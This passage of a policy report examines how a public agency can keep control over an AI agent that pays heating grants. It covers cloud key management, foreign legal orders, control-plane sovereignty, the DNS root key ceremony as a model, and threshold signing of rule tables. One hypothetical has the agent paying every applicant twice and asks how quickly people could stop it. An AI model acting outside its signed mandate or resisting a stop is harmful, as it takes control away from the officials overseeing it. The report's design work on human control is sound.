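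External keys do not solve the signing problem either. AWS supports only symmetric external keys, which encrypt and decrypt but can't make the digital signatures described here, and Microsoft limits external keys to protecting stored data. The heating agency should therefore sign its rule tables and mandates on its own equipment and upload the signed files. It does this only a few times a month, so its policy key doesn't need to be connected to the cloud.

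### Foreign legal orders

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls even if the data is stored in another country, so keeping the households' papers in a local data centre doesn't exempt them. A provider that holds only encrypted files has less to hand over, but the heating agent must decrypt a letter to read it, and on an ordinary machine the provider controls the memory that holds the decrypted text.

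Google attaches a reason code to requests for a customer's key. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists a code for third-party data requests, and its *Overview of Key Access Justifications* says customers can approve or deny requests by code. With some outside key managers, the customer's own system enforces these decisions. Google Cloud says it cannot decrypt stored data without the customer's approval under this arrangement, but the codes' accuracy depends on Google's commitment to protect them. If a court ordered Google to keep a request secret, the agency would have no independent way to check the code.

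An agency also needs to check the key manager's settings. In an older edition of Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies*, a manual for one such key manager, the default policy allowed every client and every supported reason for access, including third-party data requests. An agency could refuse every reason connected with Google, but Google Cloud's *View justifications* warns that denying requests for Google's own maintenance makes the service less reliable and hinders recovery from outages.

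Releasing keys only to attested machines reduces the exposure further, because the hardware also protects the letter while the agent reads it. The current edition of Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies* describes how a customer can restrict a key to confidential machines in a named zone or project, or with a particular name. Those settings identify the machine, but the agency would also want to check the measurement of the machine's software, so that a machine with the wrong rule table gets no key. The protection ends if the agent sends the letter to a model on another company's ordinary servers.

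A foreign order might instead require the provider to suspend the service, and no arrangement of keys can prevent that. If the agency used AWS's double encryption, it could not read its own encrypted files outside AWS, because its key opens only one of the two layers. It would need a separate backup, encrypted under a key that does not depend on AWS.

### Control over the control plane

The control plane is the set of tools administrators use to decide who may log in, which software runs, who may use each key and where logs go. Stark and Wilkie (2026) argue in *Sovereign 2.0* that a government is sovereign over a cloud service only if it keeps control of these functions, including in a crisis. On their account, a service in a domestic data centre can fail this test if its login system, logs or emergency support depend on a foreign company.

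Stark and Wilkie list four ways a government can lose control: it may no longer be able to set policy and approve actions, to operate and repair the service without outside help, to obtain and verify the logs, or to govern the keys. The heating agency could suffer one of these losses without the others. For example, it could hold every key and still depend on the provider's staff to restart the system, or have a complete copy of the log while someone else decides which software may run.

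Stark and Wilkie's most practical recommendation is to settle emergency powers in advance. They cite the 2026 drone strikes that damaged AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and ask who may move a service to another region or relax its rules when its usual region fails. They find that existing government frameworks give little guidance on this, although the frameworks cover more than where data is stored. The European Commission, for instance, scored bids for a €180 million cloud contract partly on sovereignty. *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, advisory guidance from Ireland's cyber security centre (NCSC-IE), includes a question on whether public bodies have defined and implemented key management for data, models and communications.

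*Sovereign 2.0* is a design analysis with no field results, and both its authors work at Accenture, a consultancy that could sell such work. They acknowledge that separate controls cost more and can slow incident response, and they would reserve the strictest controls for sensitive services. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe a system and act on it. For example, a contract can give the heating agency the right to stop its agent, but the agency also needs a practical way to do so at any hour.

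### The internet's root key

A key under shared control already protects the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Signatures let computers detect forged answers, in a chain that starts from one root key. IANA, a function of the nonprofit ICANN, manages that key. The company Verisign signs the root records day to day with its own key, which IANA endorses with the root key for three months at a time.

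IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the HSMs that contain the root key. Another group holds shares of the key that protects the backups, and recovery needs five of seven. Members of both groups must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN, its operating subsidiary or Verisign. Each year the holders of the recovery shares must prove that they still have them.

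The officers meet at a secure facility four times a year. The policy sets every smartcard's PIN to 11223344 and prints it, so the protection depends on the cards, the safes and the people watching. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), those present include staff from ICANN and Verisign, the outside representatives and external auditors. For the August 2026 meeting, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) publishes the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the signing logs, the hash of the signing computer's software, and a certificate for the destruction of two old modules.

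The logs from that meeting also include signatures prepared for different outcomes of a planned change of root key, including going ahead and backing out. The change took place on 11 October. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, states that it went to plan, though ICANN was assessing reports that some systems had been affected. The heating agency could also prepare for backing out by having its holders sign the fallback to the previous rule table when they sign a new one.

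The arrangement has had availability problems. In February 2020 IANA postponed a ceremony because a safe's security mechanism had malfunctioned (IANA, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock. Two months later the pandemic kept the outside officers at home. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes how they passed their secure items to different members of ICANN's staff and took part remotely. ICANN streamed the event, and the seven people who attended in person produced nine months of signatures so that nobody would need to meet again that year.

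For that ceremony, ICANN's staff held what outsiders normally hold. The board had approved the change, and anyone could watch. The emergency rules in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) go further. If the officers can't come and there is no time to wait, staff may drill open the deposit boxes that hold the officers' cards, provided they film it and create attestations. A later ceremony issues new keys for the boxes.

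The operator can bypass the threshold with a drill, but would have trouble hiding it. A government agency that gets far less public attention can't assume a bypass would be noticed, so its emergency procedure should automatically notify someone outside the agency. Multi-party control is also easier for the root key than for most government keys. The root key's holders approve one narrow kind of document four times a year, and could not approve thousands of payments.

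### Key holders for the heating grant

The heating agency should therefore reserve threshold control for rare decisions that affect many households. An HSM can sign the hourly log checkpoints automatically, and the mandate already limits individual payments. New rule tables, prompts, mandates and software manifests would need approval from three of these four holders:

| Holder | What the holder checks |
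|---|---|
| Programme: the head of grants | That the change does what the agency intends, including on past applications |
| Legal: the agency's senior lawyer | That each rule has a source in the statute and a note on anything the agency added |
| Security: the head of information security | That the file on the screen is the one the holders will sign |
| Independent auditor: an official of the national audit office | That the agency has published and logged the change |

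The head of grants would still sign each mandate as its principal, but the proxy would reject it without the threshold signature.

Suppose a manager quietly edits rule 3 to save money, so that it counts only households already cut off. The edit has no effect on the agent if the agent's machine loads only rule tables with a valid threshold signature. That signature requires three of the four key holders, who include a lawyer and an auditor, so the manager has to show the change to at least one of those two.

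The holders can't notice the change if their screens show only a hash. Each needs to see the old and new wording side by side, on a device that the manager does not control. The manager could also leave rule 3 alone and alter the file reader to drop second pages, so the file reader belongs in the signed manifest.

Suppose the agent starts paying every applicant twice on a Saturday. If stopping it took three of the four key holders, each reachable 90 percent of the time, the attempt would fail about 5 percent of the time. If any one of them could revoke the agent's mandate, the attempt would fail only if all four were out of reach, or once in 10,000 attempts. Restarting the agent should need three approvals, since by then there is time to find out what went wrong.

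A single holder could misuse this power, and someone with a stolen card could halt the grant in the coldest week of the year. To limit the damage, the holder should revoke the mandate rather than cut off the data key, so that officials can still pay grants themselves. Google Cloud tells customers that revoking its access makes all the keys in the module unavailable and the data encrypted with them inaccessible. Both the agent and the officials trying to pay households by hand would then lose access to the applications. With AWS, the temporary key copies might also let some services continue for a while after the cut-off.

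Suppose the lawyer refuses to approve a change and loses the job a week later. The lawyer's key share still works. The three remaining holders can still act, but now only when all three are available. If each is available 90 percent of the time, all three are available about 73 percent of the time.

The agency can issue new shares of the same key. In the small example, a new line f(x) = 7 + 5x gives shares of 1, 6 and 0. If the dismissed person combines the old first share, 10, with the new second share, 6, the result is 3 instead of the key, 7. But any two old shares still give 7, so the remaining holders must destroy their old shares. If the agency suspects that enough old shares survive to recover the key, it needs a new key. Microsoft advises customers to review the arrangement whenever a holder leaves.

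A minister who can dismiss a reluctant key holder and choose a willing successor can eventually obtain every approval. The minister may be entitled to dismiss a lawyer who holds a key share, but transferring that share to a successor should require a published notice and the participation of the other holders, including the auditor.

### Holders who answer to one minister

The programme, legal and security holders all work for the agency. If the minister can direct or dismiss all three, a 3-of-4 threshold gives the minister control of the policy key, and the auditor cannot prevent its use. The lawyer's professional duties offer some protection, but not as much as an employer the minister does not control. In the humanities grants case, Michael McDonald let other people use his name, which protecting a key against theft would not have prevented.

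Commercial guidance addresses a different risk. Microsoft's example of a 2-of-4 arrangement gives the keys to a technical lead, a security architect, a security engineer and an application developer, all within one organisation. That protects a company against one dishonest or careless employee, but not against an instruction from its leadership. IANA's rule on outside affiliations is the better model for a public agency, which should check who appoints, pays and can dismiss each key holder.

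Requiring all four holders would give the auditor a veto, but if each is available 90 percent of the time, all four would be available only 66 percent of the time. The agency would do better to add a second outsider, such as an official from the ombudsman's office, and require two of the three internal holders plus one of the two outsiders. This works about 96 percent of the time, slightly more often than 3-of-4, and no change can pass without approval from someone outside the agency. The agency can do this by splitting the key into two required parts, sharing one among the internal holders and the other between the outsiders.

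An elected government is entitled to change its hardship policy within the law, however, and an auditor who blocks a change because they dislike it takes over the minister's decision. An auditor who approves a rule's content may also find it hard to criticise the rule later. The outsiders should therefore confirm only that the agency has published the new rule with its legal source and followed its own procedure. If they refuse for any other reason, the minister should be able to challenge the refusal in court, and the previous rule table would stay in force until the court decides.
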